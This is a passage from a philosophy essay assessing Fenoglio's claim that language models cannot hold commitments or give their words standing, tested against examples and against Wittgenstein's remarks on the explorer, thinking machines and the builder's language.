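One objection to machine speakers would apply however much their abilities improved. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that in a conversation between a person and a language model, only the person holds words to a standard. He gives three conditions: only people determine whether the model's output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it has no standing until somebody takes it up.

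Suppose Anna asks her brother whether some mushrooms are safe. He says yes, and she is ill all night. She can demand his reasons, blame him and refuse to believe him about mushrooms again. If a language model had told her the same thing, she could complain to the company, and the company might pay her or retrain the model. But in Fenoglio's view the model would not have broken a commitment, because it never had one. He thinks that having a commitment means having a position among people who can challenge you and make you bear the consequences. He therefore says that no test of ability could show that a model has commitments, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

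Fenoglio is probably right that current models don't answer for their words as Anna's brother does for his, but it is less clear that this deprives their words of meaning. If a departure board lists the Lyon train for 10.14 and the train left at 10.04, nobody blames the board. But the listing was false, and it could be false only because it meant something. The railway is answerable for it. So perhaps somebody in the practice has to answer for how words are used, but not everything that produces a sentence has to.

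His third condition is also too strong. If Anna writes "the cat is at the vet" and her note slips behind the fridge, the note still means that the cat is at the vet, even if nobody ever finds it. Fenoglio can reply that Anna is answerable for the note because she wrote it. But then its standing comes from her, not from anyone taking it up.

### Explorers, dolls and slabs

Fenoglio presents his account as a development of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and acknowledges that he takes the concepts of commitment and entitlement from Brandom. It is unclear whether Wittgenstein himself thought meaning required them.

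At remark 206 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language is unknown to her. He asks when she would say that the people there give orders, understand them, obey them or rebel against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind". At 207 he imagines that the people seem to behave sensibly and talk as they work, and that if someone gags them, their work falls into confusion. But the explorer can find no regular connection between their sounds and their actions. Wittgenstein says that there isn't enough regularity for us to call these sounds a language.

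These people lack a regular connection between what they say and what they do. Wittgenstein doesn't mention sanctions or entitlement. By this standard, a model's abilities do matter, because a robot that regularly carries the box to the shelf when ordered to has some of the regularity the explorer was looking for.

How much this helps depends on who is supposed to share the behaviour. According to *Philosophical Investigations 206*, Richard Raatzsch's essay in Philipp and Raatzsch's *Essays on Wittgenstein* (1993), Baker and Hacker take Wittgenstein to mean that behaviour common to mankind enables us to interpret strangers. A robot that never eats, hurts itself or runs from a bear would then give us little basis for interpretation. Eike von Savigny thought Wittgenstein meant behaviour that the strangers share with one another. On his reading, creatures very unlike us could have a language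 if they shared a way of acting, and Wu and Xiao's networks might have the faint beginnings of one. Baker and Hacker's reading fits the usual English translation better, but the German also allows von Savigny's.

Wittgenstein's remarks on thinking machines give Fenoglio more support. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in their *Introduction* to a collection on Wittgenstein and artificial intelligence, point out that he had already asked in the *Blue Book* whether a machine could think. He compared the question to asking whether the number three has a colour, and said the difficulty wasn't that nobody had yet built a suitable machine. At 360 in the *Investigations*, he still denies that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement. So he would agree with Fenoglio that a score of 61 out of 100 doesn't settle the matter.

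But Wittgenstein's reason in the later book is different from Fenoglio's. He appeals to likeness to a human being, and adds that we also say of dolls and spirits that they think. At 359 he asks whether the human body isn't about as close as anything could come to being a machine that thinks. Likeness comes in degrees, and much of it is in behaviour, so it is hard to see how he could say in advance that no change in what machines do would make any difference. Fenoglio therefore adds something to Wittgenstein by drawing a fixed line between participants and everything else, and Wittgenstein might not have welcomed it.

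Wittgenstein would certainly have wanted more than the ability to fetch things. He treats correction as part of use, and a speaker has to be able to give it as well as take it. A language model can already generate a correction when a user is wrong about Peano, but Fenoglio and his opponents disagree about whether it thereby takes part in the practice or only produces words for her to use. Wittgenstein's example of the builder's assistant doesn't settle this. The assistant obeys four calls and never gives a reason, and Wittgenstein was willing to call those four calls a complete language, but he was imagining a human assistant, not a machine.
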